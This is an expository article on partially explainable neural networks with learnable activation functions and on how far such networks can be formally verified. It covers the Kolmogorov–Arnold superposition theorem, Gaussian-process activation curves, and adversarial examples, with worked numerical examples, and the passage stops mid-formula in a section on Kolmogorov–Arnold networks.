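# Partially explainable neural networks with learnable activation functions, and how far they can be verified

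## What it means to explain part of a network, and to verify one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Such functions classify images, detect forged banknotes and generate text, but in most of them the constants mean nothing to a person. Explainability researchers try to state in human terms what a network, or part of it, computes. Verification researchers try to prove that a network has a given property, for instance that a small change to an image never changes its label. Partially explainable networks belong to both fields. Their builders design them so that a person can plot part of the computation or write it as a formula, often by letting training shape the functions inside the network as well as the constants. Researchers can then ask what they can prove about the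 readable part.

### Neurons, layers and training

A neural network applies layers of neurons one after another. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function of one variable, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function σ turns an input vector x into σ(Ax + b). Without the nonlinearity, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

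Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to run by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed three ReLU neurons whose weighted sums are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. The output neuron adds the first two results and subtracts the third. For the input (3, 2), the sums are 1, 2 and −2, ReLU turns them into 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. The network always returns the larger input. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, with a bias of 0.07 on the output. The input (3, 2) now gives 3.049, and it is no longer obvious what the network computes, as is usually the case with trained networks.

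Training starts from arbitrary weights, measures the error on examples with a loss function, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In this method, called gradient descent, the new weight equals the old weight minus η times the slope of the loss, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, with a single weight of 2, an input of 2 and a desired output of 6, the output is 2 × 2 = 4. The loss, here the squared error, is 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With η = 0.05, the weight becomes 2.4, the output becomes 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44.

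Gradient descent can adjust activation functions as well as weights. In *Scalable Partial Explainability in Neural Networks via Flexible Activation Functions*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2020) define the shape of each activation function with a handful of control points, each a pair of coordinates, and let gradient descent move the points. The result is a learnable activation function, a curve that anyone can plot after training.

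### Which part is readable

A network is partially explainable if people can state some identified part of its computation in readable form, while the rest stays opaque or does not need to be stated. It is therefore useful to ask which part of the network a claim of partial explainability covers.

For Sun and colleagues, the explainable part is the function inside each neuron. By the superposition theorem, any continuous function of many variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. Their network is structured this way, so it contains only curves and sums. Their banknote classifier has five inputs and twelve curves. A person can look at all twelve, but plotting each one does not briefly explain what they do together. Sun and colleagues report that adding neurons and control points lowers the error but makes the explanation harder to follow.

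Other designs let a person read how features are combined. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) calls a model readable if its prediction has the form g(π(x), z), where π(x) gives the weights, z contains features a person can interpret, and g is a simple aggregation such as a weighted sum. For any input, a person can then see which features were used and how much weight each had. Under this definition, the part of the model that computes the weights does not have to be interpretable.

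A designer may also settle for making only the last stage explainable. In a concept bottleneck model, a possibly complicated network maps the raw input to concepts that people understand, and a simpler model maps the concepts to a label. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) uses a decision tree for the second step and lets it pass difficult cases to a black box. On a standard set of bird photographs, a tree of depth 8 matched the accuracy of a model whose second step had 60,000 parameters, and the tree decided 57% of the inputs by itself. "Partial" here refers to a share of the inputs, whereas Sun and colleagues use it to mean a share of the computation.

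Someone with a finished model can instead train a sparse, readable network to imitate one of its layers. Findings about this copy apply to the original layer only as far as the two behave alike.

The part a designer picks limits what the explanation can cover. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a subset of the parameters accounts for 70% of the steps between input and output. Even a perfect interpretation of that subset would explain no more than that 70%. An older result also gives reason to doubt that the neurons of an ordinary network are the right part to interpret. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single neuron with those that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons,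 and the two sets looked equally coherent.

### Explanations added after training

Most explanation methods take a trained model, whatever its design, and score its inputs. A saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes variants of an input by removing pieces of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image. LIME runs the model on each variant and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. It uses the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

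Such scores can expose faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that its predictions depended on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The scores come without a stated range of validity. For Bollig's maximum network, a linear fit close to the input (3, 2) gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0. This fit is exact near that input but wrong as soon as x₂ passes 3, and the coefficients don't show where that boundary is. Schwartz and colleagues object that users of LIME, SHAP and related methods typically know neither how accurate the approximation is nor where it holds. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026)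 attributes the weakness to the use of auxiliary approximations in place of the model's own computation. In a network that is readable by design, the explanation is the computation, or an identified piece of it. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for structure inside networks not designed to be readable, fits neither description, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as a third kind.

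### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property P of the output. It asks whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

A single counterexample, meaning an input in X for which P fails, refutes the property. Robustness is the most studied case. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a handwritten 7, where X contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and P requires the score for "7" to exceed all other scores. If some input features are instead fixed and only the others vary across X, a proof shows that the fixed features suffice for the prediction.

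Many requirements people have for a network do not fit this form. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably no longer need the network. Robustness does fit, as does the requirement that a loan decision stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes, although the formula for the loan requirement compares two inputs.

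A verifier, the program that handles a query, returns one of three results: the property holds, the property fails (with a counterexample), or unknown. In the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct definite answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

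A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always terminates with an answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" whenever the property is true. Completeness alone is also easy to achieve under that definition, since a plain search for counterexamples is complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none.

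Bollig's maximum network shows how a sound verification method can fail to prove a true property. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the output cannot exceed 1, because it is the larger input. A quick verifier might bound each neuron separately. After ReLU, the first two neurons each lie between 0 and 1 and the third is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Bounding the neurons separately misses the link between the first two, which cannot both be 1 because the first reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1. The verifier must then return "unknown" or split the input region into smaller pieces and try again. Exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that they quickly become intractable at realistic sizes.

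### Why testing on samples is not enough

Running a network on many inputs takes far less computation than a proof, but it cannot replace one because it can miss adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues found such inputs by optimisation, searching for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. They describe them as "pockets" that random sampling around an image has little chance of hitting. For one network trained on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors, while tailored changes averaging 0.065 made the network misclassify every image.

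More than a decade later, the problem remains. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard image classifier is 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255. They add that accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound on true robustness, because someone may devise a stronger attack.

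In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced hidden failures of this kind. They trained 26 small networks, each with ten planted counterexamples, and then attacked them with several methods, one of which restarted its search 1,000 times and took 5,000 steps each time. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

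### Readable, correctly read, proved

It is easy to mistake one claim about a readable network for a stronger one. A function is readable if a person can understand its plot or formula. The reading is correct if the person's description matches the function. A property is proved if it is shown to hold for every input in a stated region. Proof does not require readability, since verifiers certify properties of image classifiers that nobody can read.

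Bollig's second network has a clear but incorrect interpretation. Bollig lists its output for three inputs, and anyone who saw only those would describe the network as an approximate maximum. The output for a fourth input, which is easy to calculate from the weights, contradicts that description.

| Input | Larger input | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 3.049 |
| (4, 9) | 9 | 9.026 |
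| (4, 93) | 93 | 92.79 |
| (−3, −2) | −2 | 0.07 |

For the last input all three sums are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and only the output bias is left.

Even in one variable, a plot is no proof. Take the function

g(x) = 0.2 + x − 2 · max(0, 1 − 500 · |x − 0.537|)

for x between 0 and 1, and ask whether g(x) is positive throughout. A plotting program that evaluates g at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 draws a straight line from 0.2 to 1.2. The natural reading is g(x) = 0.2 + x, and all 101 points agree with it exactly. Between 0.535 and 0.539, however, the function drops, and at 0.537 it equals −1.263. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce such a dip.

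Random test points are not much better. The function is negative on about 0.25% of the interval, so a hundred random points have about a 78% chance of all missing that part. If a failure required five inputs to fall into such narrow ranges at once, it would occupy about one part in ten trillion of the input space.

Yet five evaluations are enough to answer the query. The function consists of straight pieces that meet at 0.535, 0.537 and 0.539, and each piece has its lowest value at one of its ends. It is therefore enough to check those three points and 0 and 1, where the values are 0.735, −1.263, 0.739, 0.2 and 1.2. The value at 0.537 is negative, so that point is a counterexample. If all five values had been positive, they would have proved that the function is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The plot used twenty times as many values but proved nothing, because it was made without knowing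 what the function does between them.

A proof about an incorrect reading of the network can also be valid. It is easy to prove that 0.2 + x is positive between 0 and 1, but that is not the function the network computes.

The banknote classifier of Sun and colleagues raises the same issue in practice. Its fifth input is artificial noise, and they conclude from the narrow range of the learned curves that it contributes extremely little to the result. This interpretation is plausible because the method favours smooth curves, but they only inspect the curves and do not verify it. Verifying it would mean choosing a tolerance δ and checking whether varying the noise over its whole range, with the other four inputs fixed at any values, can ever move the output by more than δ.

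## Building a network from learned one-variable functions

The banknote classifier of Sun and colleagues takes its layout from a theorem in pure mathematics and its curves from a statistical method for drawing smooth lines through points. Both are simple enough to work through by hand. Sun and colleagues published the full paper in 2020 and a two-page student abstract at the AI conference AAAI in 2021.

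### The superposition theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be made by nesting continuous functions of two. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved him wrong in 1957. Kolmogorov's result is the more surprising one, because it needs only functions of one variable and addition. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give the formula. If D inputs each lie between 0 and 1, every continuous function f of them has the form

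f(x₁, …, x_D) = Σᵣ Φᵣ( Σᵢ φᵣᵢ(xᵢ) ), with r running from 0 to 2D and i from 1 to D.

Each inner function φᵣᵢ takes a single input. Each outer function Φᵣ takes the sum of D inner results, and the output is the sum of the 2D + 1 outer results. Five inputs require 55 inner and 11 outer functions. The inner functions are universal, meaning the same 55 work for every f and only the outer functions change.

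Some functions need far fewer terms if one may choose the inner functions to suit them. The maximum of two numbers, which Bollig's network computed with three ReLU neurons, is half their sum plus half their distance:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This has the theorem's form with two terms. In the first, both inner functions leave their input unchanged and the outer function halves the sum. In the second, the inner functions are x₁ and −x₂, and the outer function takes half the absolute value of their sum. For the input (3, 2), the terms are 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3. All six functions are easy to plot and understand, but they were chosen specifically for the maximum, whereas Kolmogorov's inner functions have to be the same for every f.

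### Units and the repetition level

Sun and colleagues keep the form of the equation and let training shape every function in it, inner and outer. They call one outer function together with its D inner functions a unit. The only setting of the layout is the repetition level R, which replaces 2D as the upper limit of r, so the network has R + 1 units:

F(x₁, …, x_D) = Σᵣ Φᵣ( Σᵢ φᵣᵢ(xᵢ) ), with r running from 0 to R.

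With R = 0, the network has one unit, and the inputs can influence the output only through the sum inside it. Each additional unit computes another sum with its own inner curves, so raising R makes the network wider but not deeper. The banknote classifier has R = 1, so it has two units.

The connections have no weights and the neurons no biases. Each inner neuron receives its input unchanged, and its curve does the scaling and shifting. To compute ReLU(2x − 1), for example, the network would need a curve that is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. A reader therefore has only the curves to examine.

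### Curves from Gaussian processes

The rule that turns a neuron's control points into a curve comes from Gaussian processes. The textbook chapter *Regression* defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. For a curve, the random variables are its heights at all possible inputs, so a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves.

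The shape of the random curves depends on the kernel, a formula for how strongly the heights at two inputs vary together. If the kernel is large for nearby inputs and small for distant ones, the curves are smooth, with neighbouring heights almost equal and distant heights only weakly related. If some points of the curve are known, one could draw a great many random curves, discard those that miss the points and average the rest. This average is called the posterior mean, and it can be calculated directly with a short formula.

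The known points are ordinarily measurements, but nobody has measured what a hidden neuron should output. Urban, Basalla and van der Smagt (2017), in *Gaussian Process Neurons Learn Stochastic Activation Functions*, solved this by giving each neuron "virtual observations", artificial points that are adjusted during training. Each point has a position, a height and a variance, and the network passes the resulting uncertainty from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues, who cite this work, use a simpler version that keeps the positions and heights but uses only the mean curve. They suggest that the variance could later be used to quantify the model's uncertainty. However, their control points are adjustable parameters rather than data, so a small variance would not by itself mean that the data support the curve.

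For the kernel they choose the rational quadratic,

k(a, b) = v · (1 + (a − b)² / (2αℓ²))^(−α).

Here v sets the overall height of the curves, the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which a curve can change noticeably, and α controls how quickly the link between two heights fades with distance. With all three equal to 1, the kernel is 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.074 at distance 5. The more common squared exponential kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2), is 0.61 at distance 1 but only about 0.000004 at distance 5. Because of the longer tail, the curve's value at an input far from every control point still depends measurably on them, so the error there can still move them during training. Sun and colleagues give this as one reason for their choice of kernel.

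They also assume that the heights of the control points contain some noise, with a variance written here as τ. Let x₁ to xₙ now stand for the positions of a neuron's n control points and y for the list of their heights. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of positions, and C = K + τI the same table with τ added along the diagonal. The activation function is then

φ(x) = c₁·k(x₁, x) + … + cₙ·k(xₙ, x), where c = C⁻¹y.

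Each learned curve is a sum of n bumps, one centred on each control point. The matrix C⁻¹ sets the size of the bumps so that their sum passes through the control points if τ is zero, and near them if τ is above zero. When τ is above zero and a control point is far out of line with its neighbours, the curve moves only part of the way towards it. Sun and colleagues rely on this to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training examples.

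### One curve in numbers

Take two control points, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), with v, α and ℓ equal to 1. Their distance is 2, so the kernel between them is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. A noise variance of 1/3, large but convenient, gives C the value 4/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it. Its inverse has 4/5 on the diagonal and −1/5 off it. Multiplying by the heights 0 and 1 gives c₁ = −1/5 and c₂ = 4/5, and the activation function is

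φ(x) = −0.2 / (1 + (x + 1)²/2) + 0.8 / (1 + (x − 1)²/2).

Without noise, the same steps give coefficients of −0.375 and 1.125.

| Input x | Without noise | With noise variance 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.244 |

The curve without noise passes through both control points. With noise it is flatter and misses the upper point by more than a quarter. A plot drawn only between the control points would miss the behavior in the last row. Past the right-hand point both curves turn down, and further out they approach zero, because the method assumes an average height of zero where it has no points nearby. A neuron can therefore give an ordinary output for an unusually large input.

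The kernel constants are also adjustable, and Sun and colleagues choose them by minimising yᵀC⁻¹y + log|C|. The first term is large when the control points are improbable under the kernel, and the second grows with the variety of curves that the kernel allows. In the example, the total is 1.31 with the noise and 1.01 without it. If the optimiser can also change τ, it would lower the total here by removing the smoothing altogether. The protection that the noise gives therefore depends on whether someone fixes its size in advance.

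### How training moves the points

Suppose this neuron is the whole model and should return 1 for the input 0. It returns 0.4, so the squared error is 0.36, and the slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 · (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. Gradient descent also requires the slope of the output with respect to each coordinate of each control point. Sun and colleagues estimate this by finite differences. They change the coordinate slightly, recompute the output and divide the change in output by the change in the coordinate. For instance, moving the right-hand point from 1 to 1.01 lowers the output from 0.4 to about 0.397, a slope of −0.3. Multiplying this by −1.2 gives the slope of the error with respect to that coordinate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is as follows.

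| Coordinate | Slope of the output | Slope of the error | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the left point | 0.40 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Height of the right point | 0.40 | −0.48 | 1 | 1.048 |
| Position of the left point | −0.14 | 0.17 | −1 | −1.017 |
| Position of the right point | −0.30 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.964 |

Both points rise, and the right-hand one also moves towards the input where the output was too low. With the kernel constants held fixed, the neuron now returns 0.452 for the input 0, and the squared error drops to 0.30. The whole curve has changed, most of all near the points.

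In the full network, an inner neuron affects the output only through its outer neuron. By the chain rule, the slope of the error with respect to one of the inner neuron's control points is the product of three slopes: that of the error with respect to the network's output, that of the outer curve at the current sum, and that of the inner curve's output with respect to the control point. When the outer curve is flat, the second slope is near zero, so the inner curves of that unit hardly change. Sun and colleagues estimate this slope by finite differences as well. They also tried exact derivatives and saw no clear gain in accuracy.

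Training the banknote model took 428 seconds on an ordinary eight-core processor. It started from random control points and made 1,000 passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the inner functions and 0.001 for the outer ones.

### How many numbers the published model contains

Two units, each with five inner functions and one outer function, contain 12 functions in total. Each function has six control points with two coordinates each, which gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 trainable numbers. If every function has its own v, α and ℓ, these add another 36. An ordinary network with five inputs, one hidden layer of 20 neurons and one output has 141 weights and biases, so the readable model is about as large as a small opaque one.

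Sun and colleagues describe the trained model as symbolic because it can be written as a formula. They prefer Gaussian processes to splines (curves pieced together from polynomials), partly because they consider splines harder to write this way. The formula is long because every function is a sum of six bumps, which makes 72 bumps in total. The 12 bumps in the outer functions act on sums of the other 60.

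In general the number of functions is (R + 1)(D + 1). This number grows in proportion to the number of units, as Sun and colleagues point out, but also with the number of inputs. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a single unit would require 785 plots. Sun and colleagues propose their model as a final interpretation layer for a deep network, where opaque layers would first reduce the picture to a few features and the curves would explain only what happens to those features afterwards.

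### What the theorem guarantees for two units

Sun and colleagues justify their layout with an approximate form of the superposition theorem, which states that for some R no greater than 2D, networks of this shape can come as close as desired to any continuous function. This is correct because R = 2D is enough, but it does not imply that a smaller R is enough. For five inputs, R = 2D means R = 10, or 11 units, while the published model has two units.

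As *A simpler proof of Sternfeld's Theorem* (2021) explains, work by Yaki Sternfeld in the 1980s implies that the number of terms in Kolmogorov's theorem, 2D + 1, cannot be decreased. This lower bound applies to universal inner functions, so a network that learns its inner functions for one task may need fewer terms. For example, the maximum of two numbers can be written with two terms, whereas the theorem uses five.

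Two tailored units still have limits, and a function of four inputs is enough to find one:

f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄.

Differentiate a unit's output first by one input xᵢ and then by another, xⱼ. The result is the second derivative of the outer function times the slopes of the two inner functions. At any given point, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the slopes of the inner functions in the two units, and A and B the second derivatives of the outer functions. If the network equals f, then

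A·aᵢ·aⱼ + B·bᵢ·bⱼ

must be 1 for the input pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), which occur as products in f, and 0 for (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 4), which do not. The zeros for (1, 3) and (1, 4) mean that the arrows (a₃, b₃) and (a₄, b₄) are both perpendicular to the arrow (A·a₁, B·b₁). None of the three has length zero, or one of the required 1s would be impossible. In a plane, two arrows perpendicular to a third are multiples of each other. The value for (2, 3) is therefore a multiple of the value for (2, 4), which is 0. But it has to be 1.

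So no network with R = 1 and smooth curves can equal this function, however many control points it has. Three units can equal it, at least for positive inputs, because one unit can compute x₁x₂ as exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂) and the other two can compute the remaining products the same way. The argument rules out exact equality but doesn't show how closely two units could approximate the function. It does show that R limits what the network can express, and that a builder has to choose R by trying several values on the task.

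Using all 11 units would not be enough to restore the guarantee either, because the theorem allows arbitrary continuous functions, while six control points describe only a small family of smooth ones. The number of control points would have to grow without limit as the required error shrinks. Even then, the theorem would establish only that suitable curves exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

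Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, lists further mistakes in how neural network papers state the theorem. Many apply it to every function of several variables, although Kolmogorov proved it only for continuous ones. Others apply it to any bounded region, although the original theorem requires the region to include its boundary. Ismailov adds that newer results cover these cases, so the papers make true statements but cite the wrong result for them.

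### Is Kolmogorov's theorem relevant to neural networks?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a foundation for networks with several layers. Girosi and Poggio (1989) rejected the idea in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, and Poggio and Girosi (1989) gave their reasons in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. They argued that a network that learns from examples needs smooth functions to generalise to new inputs and tolerate noise, but Kolmogorov's inner functions are extremely rough. A useful network also has fixed functions with adjustable parameters, whereas Kolmogorov's outer functions can take any shape, so the theorem gives a learner no definite parameters to adjust. Writing down those outer functions takes at least as much information as writing down f itself.

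*The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) illustrates both complaints with a construction that drops the continuity requirement and needs only a single term. In decimal digits, if x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.71, one inner function spreads out the digits of x₁ to give 0.2050, and the other turns x₂ into 0.0701. Their sum is 0.2751. An outer function can recover both inputs from the digits of this sum and return the value of f at (x₁, x₂). The same inner functions work for every f.

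But these functions are discontinuous. As x₁ passes 0.5, its inner function jumps from about 0.409 to 0.5. The outer function also jumps, even when it only has to return x₂. The code 0.4999 stands for the inputs 0.49 and 0.99, and the code 0.5000 for 0.50 and 0.00, so a tiny step in the code must change the output from 0.99 to 0. Kolmogorov's construction makes all the functions continuous, but it needs 2D + 1 terms.

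*Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) explains where that number comes from. Each inner function can be pictured as a staircase, with flat steps joined by short steep slopes. The steps divide the input space into small boxes with thin gaps between them. The sum of the staircases maps each box to its own interval, and the outer function assigns that interval the value f has in the box. This fails for points in the gaps, so the construction uses several sets of staircases, shifted so that each coordinate of a point falls on a slope in at most one set. With five inputs, a point can then lie in a gap in at most five sets, so out of eleven sets, at least six have it in a box, which is a majority. With only two sets, a point can have one coordinate on a slope in each and lie in no box.

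Kurkova answered Girosi and Poggio by settling for approximation instead of exact representation. The rough inner functions are limits of ever finer staircase functions, and a staircase with finitely many steps is easy to approximate with the S-shaped activation functions then in common use. If a small error is acceptable, smooth functions with finitely many parameters are therefore enough, which answers both objections. But the network can be very large. For D inputs, Kurkova estimated Dm(m + 1) neurons in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)^D in the second, where m grows with the accuracy required. With five inputs and m = 11, that is 660 neurons in the first layer and about 30 million in the second. Kurkova acknowledged that other mathematicians had already shown one hidden layer to be enough for approximation, but defended the two-layer approach because it shows how to construct the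 network.

Later work has confirmed the mathematical objection and refined the remedy. Noorizadegan and colleagues trace results from the 1960s to 2019 showing that the universal inner functions can have bounded steepness but cannot all have a continuous slope. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, therefore call the search for a smooth exact version futile and construct a smooth approximate one. For target functions of bounded steepness, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of outer terms, so halving the error takes twice as many terms. They also found a mistake in the spline network that Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh published in 2003, one of the works Sun and colleagues cite in support of their layout. Igelnik and Parikh assumed that the slopes of their functions stay bounded as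 the network grows, but Song and colleagues show that the slopes in the narrow gaps increase with powers of N.

Schmidt-Hieber instead interprets the theorem as a description of a deep network. A variant of the digit construction makes the outer function continuous whenever f is continuous, and a deep ReLU network can approximate the inner function, using most of its layers to do so. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) build on Kurkova's remedy instead. They use a small ordinary network for each input, add the results and pass the sums through splines.

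The dispute was about learning and approximation, but for someone who wants to interpret a network, the exact theorem would be a poor model even if training could find its functions. Universal inner functions are the same for banknotes as for weather forecasts, so plotting them would reveal nothing about either. Everything specific to the task would be in the outer functions, which act on a scrambled encoding of the inputs. Smoothness alone does not solve this problem. In the construction of Song and colleagues, the input weights still differ by powers of N, much as the place values of decimal digits differ by powers of ten.

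A small number of functions doesn't guarantee readability either. Ismailov describes a smooth activation function that lets a single neuron approximate every continuous function of one variable, but nobody could read that activation function. It contains a list of polynomials, placed one after another along the number line, and shifting the input selects the right one.

The curves of Sun and colleagues depart from the theorem in ways that make them readable. Training fits the inner functions to the task, the kernel favours smooth shapes, and there are only twelve curves.

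## Choosing a learnable or designed activation function

Gaussian-process curves are one way to give a neuron an adjustable shape. Hammad (2024) reviews many others in *Deep Learning Activation Functions*, some of which add just one or two adjustable constants to a standard function. The parametric ReLU learns its slope for negative sums, and Swish, u · sigmoid(βu), can learn β, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Hammad notes that such functions end up close to the shape they started from, so a reader learns little from a plot of one. Plots are more useful for functions assembled from many simple pieces, which can take almost any shape.

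Whether the function is placed on a neuron or a connection also affects how easy its plot is to interpret. A neuron's function takes a weighted sum of all the neuron's inputs, so its plot is only as interpretable as that sum. A function on a connection takes a single number, which in the first layer is an input feature with a name and a unit.

### Hinges, splines and kernels

In 2014 Forest Agostinelli and colleagues proposed the adaptive piecewise linear unit. For a summed input u it computes

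φ(u) = max(0, u) + a₁ · max(0, b₁ − u) + … + a_S · max(0, b_S − u).

Training adjusts the slopes a and the hinge positions b, so using S hinges adds 2S learned parameters per neuron. A single hinge at 0 with a = 1 turns ReLU into |u|, the outer function in the exact formula for the maximum of two numbers. The same hinge with a = −1 gives a straight line. The added terms are zero to the right of the last hinge, so every such function equals φ(u) = u for large enough u.

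A network of these units is still a ReLU network, so exact verification methods for ReLU networks apply to it. Hammad warns that functions built from separate segments may have gaps where the segments meet, and that using many segments can lead to overfitting. Agostinelli's formula has no gaps because each term is continuous, but its slope still changes abruptly at every hinge.

Adaptive splines smooth out the corners by joining cubic pieces at fixed, evenly spaced positions, and training changes only the heights. *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) describes, as a side experiment, a network with the usual weights and a spline on each neuron. Someone who already has an ordinary trained network can start from it and fine-tune the shapes.

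Simone Scardapane and colleagues use kernels instead:

φ(u) = α₁ · k(d₁, u) + … + αₙ · k(dₙ, u).

Like Sun's method, this method builds curves from sums of bumps, but it keeps the positions d fixed and trains the coefficients α directly, with no matrix to invert. This is faster, but it lacks the noise variance that smoothed Sun's curves, so a builder who wants smooth plots has to penalise large coefficients separately.

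### Neurons that read as rules

*NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) reverses the usual order of operations in a neuron by applying a separate function to each input and then adding the results. In the simplest version, each function is a step that outputs 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other.

One example is a network for MONK-2, an artificial data set with six attributes that take whole values from 1 to 4. The class depends on whether exactly two attributes equal 1. The network's first neuron applies a step function to each attribute, giving 1 for values below 1.1, so its sum counts the attributes that equal 1. Two neurons in the next layer check whether this count is above 1.9 and whether it is below 2.1. The output neuron requires both, so a person can read the rule from the thresholds.

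Gradient descent cannot train a step function because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so Siciliano and colleagues also use sigmoids, σ(w(x − b)), and products of S-shaped curves that can pick out an interval. They interpret a sigmoid as a soft version of the rule "x is above b" or "x is below b", and acknowledge that replacing the sigmoid with the strict rule only approximates the network.

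The approximation can reverse the network's answer. Suppose the MONK-2 network had the same thresholds but used sigmoids with w = −10 in its first layer. An attribute equal to 1 would then contribute σ(1) = 0.73 instead of 1, and any other value almost nothing. Two attributes equal to 1 would add up to 1.46, below the threshold of 1.9, so the network would not detect that case even though its thresholds would still be set for "exactly two".

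Siciliano and colleagues report better results than decision trees and logistic regression on several tabular data sets, and results at least comparable to those of standard networks. They also prove that their neurons lose no expressive power. However, the output takes longer to interpret because every step there has its own coefficient. With n steps, a full description lists 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for n = 20.

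Activation functions based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, have a parameter with a logical meaning. A uninorm combines truth values and has a neutral value ν, which leaves any value combined with it unchanged. Orsolya Csiszár and colleagues derived learnable activation functions from uninorms. For two equally weighted inputs, the basic form is x + y − ν, cut off at 0 and 1.

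| Neutral value ν | Output for inputs 0.9 and 0.3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | AND: both must be high |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | A high value partly makes up for a low one |
| 0 | 1 | OR: one high value is enough |

Training uses a smoothed version of the cut-off and can adjust ν along with the weights. The drawback is that every input has to be a degree of truth, so somebody must first decide, for instance, how true "high income" is at each income. That choice is part of the explanation.

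### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Liu and colleagues propose the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which has a learned function on every connection and neurons that only add their inputs. A KAN can have any number of layers, and a list of its layer sizes describes its shape. The banknote classifier has the shape [5, 2, 1], for five inputs, two hidden neurons and one output.

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, write the function on a connection as

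φ(x) = w_b · b(x) + w_s · (c₁B₁(x) + … + c_{G+K}B_{G+K}(x)).

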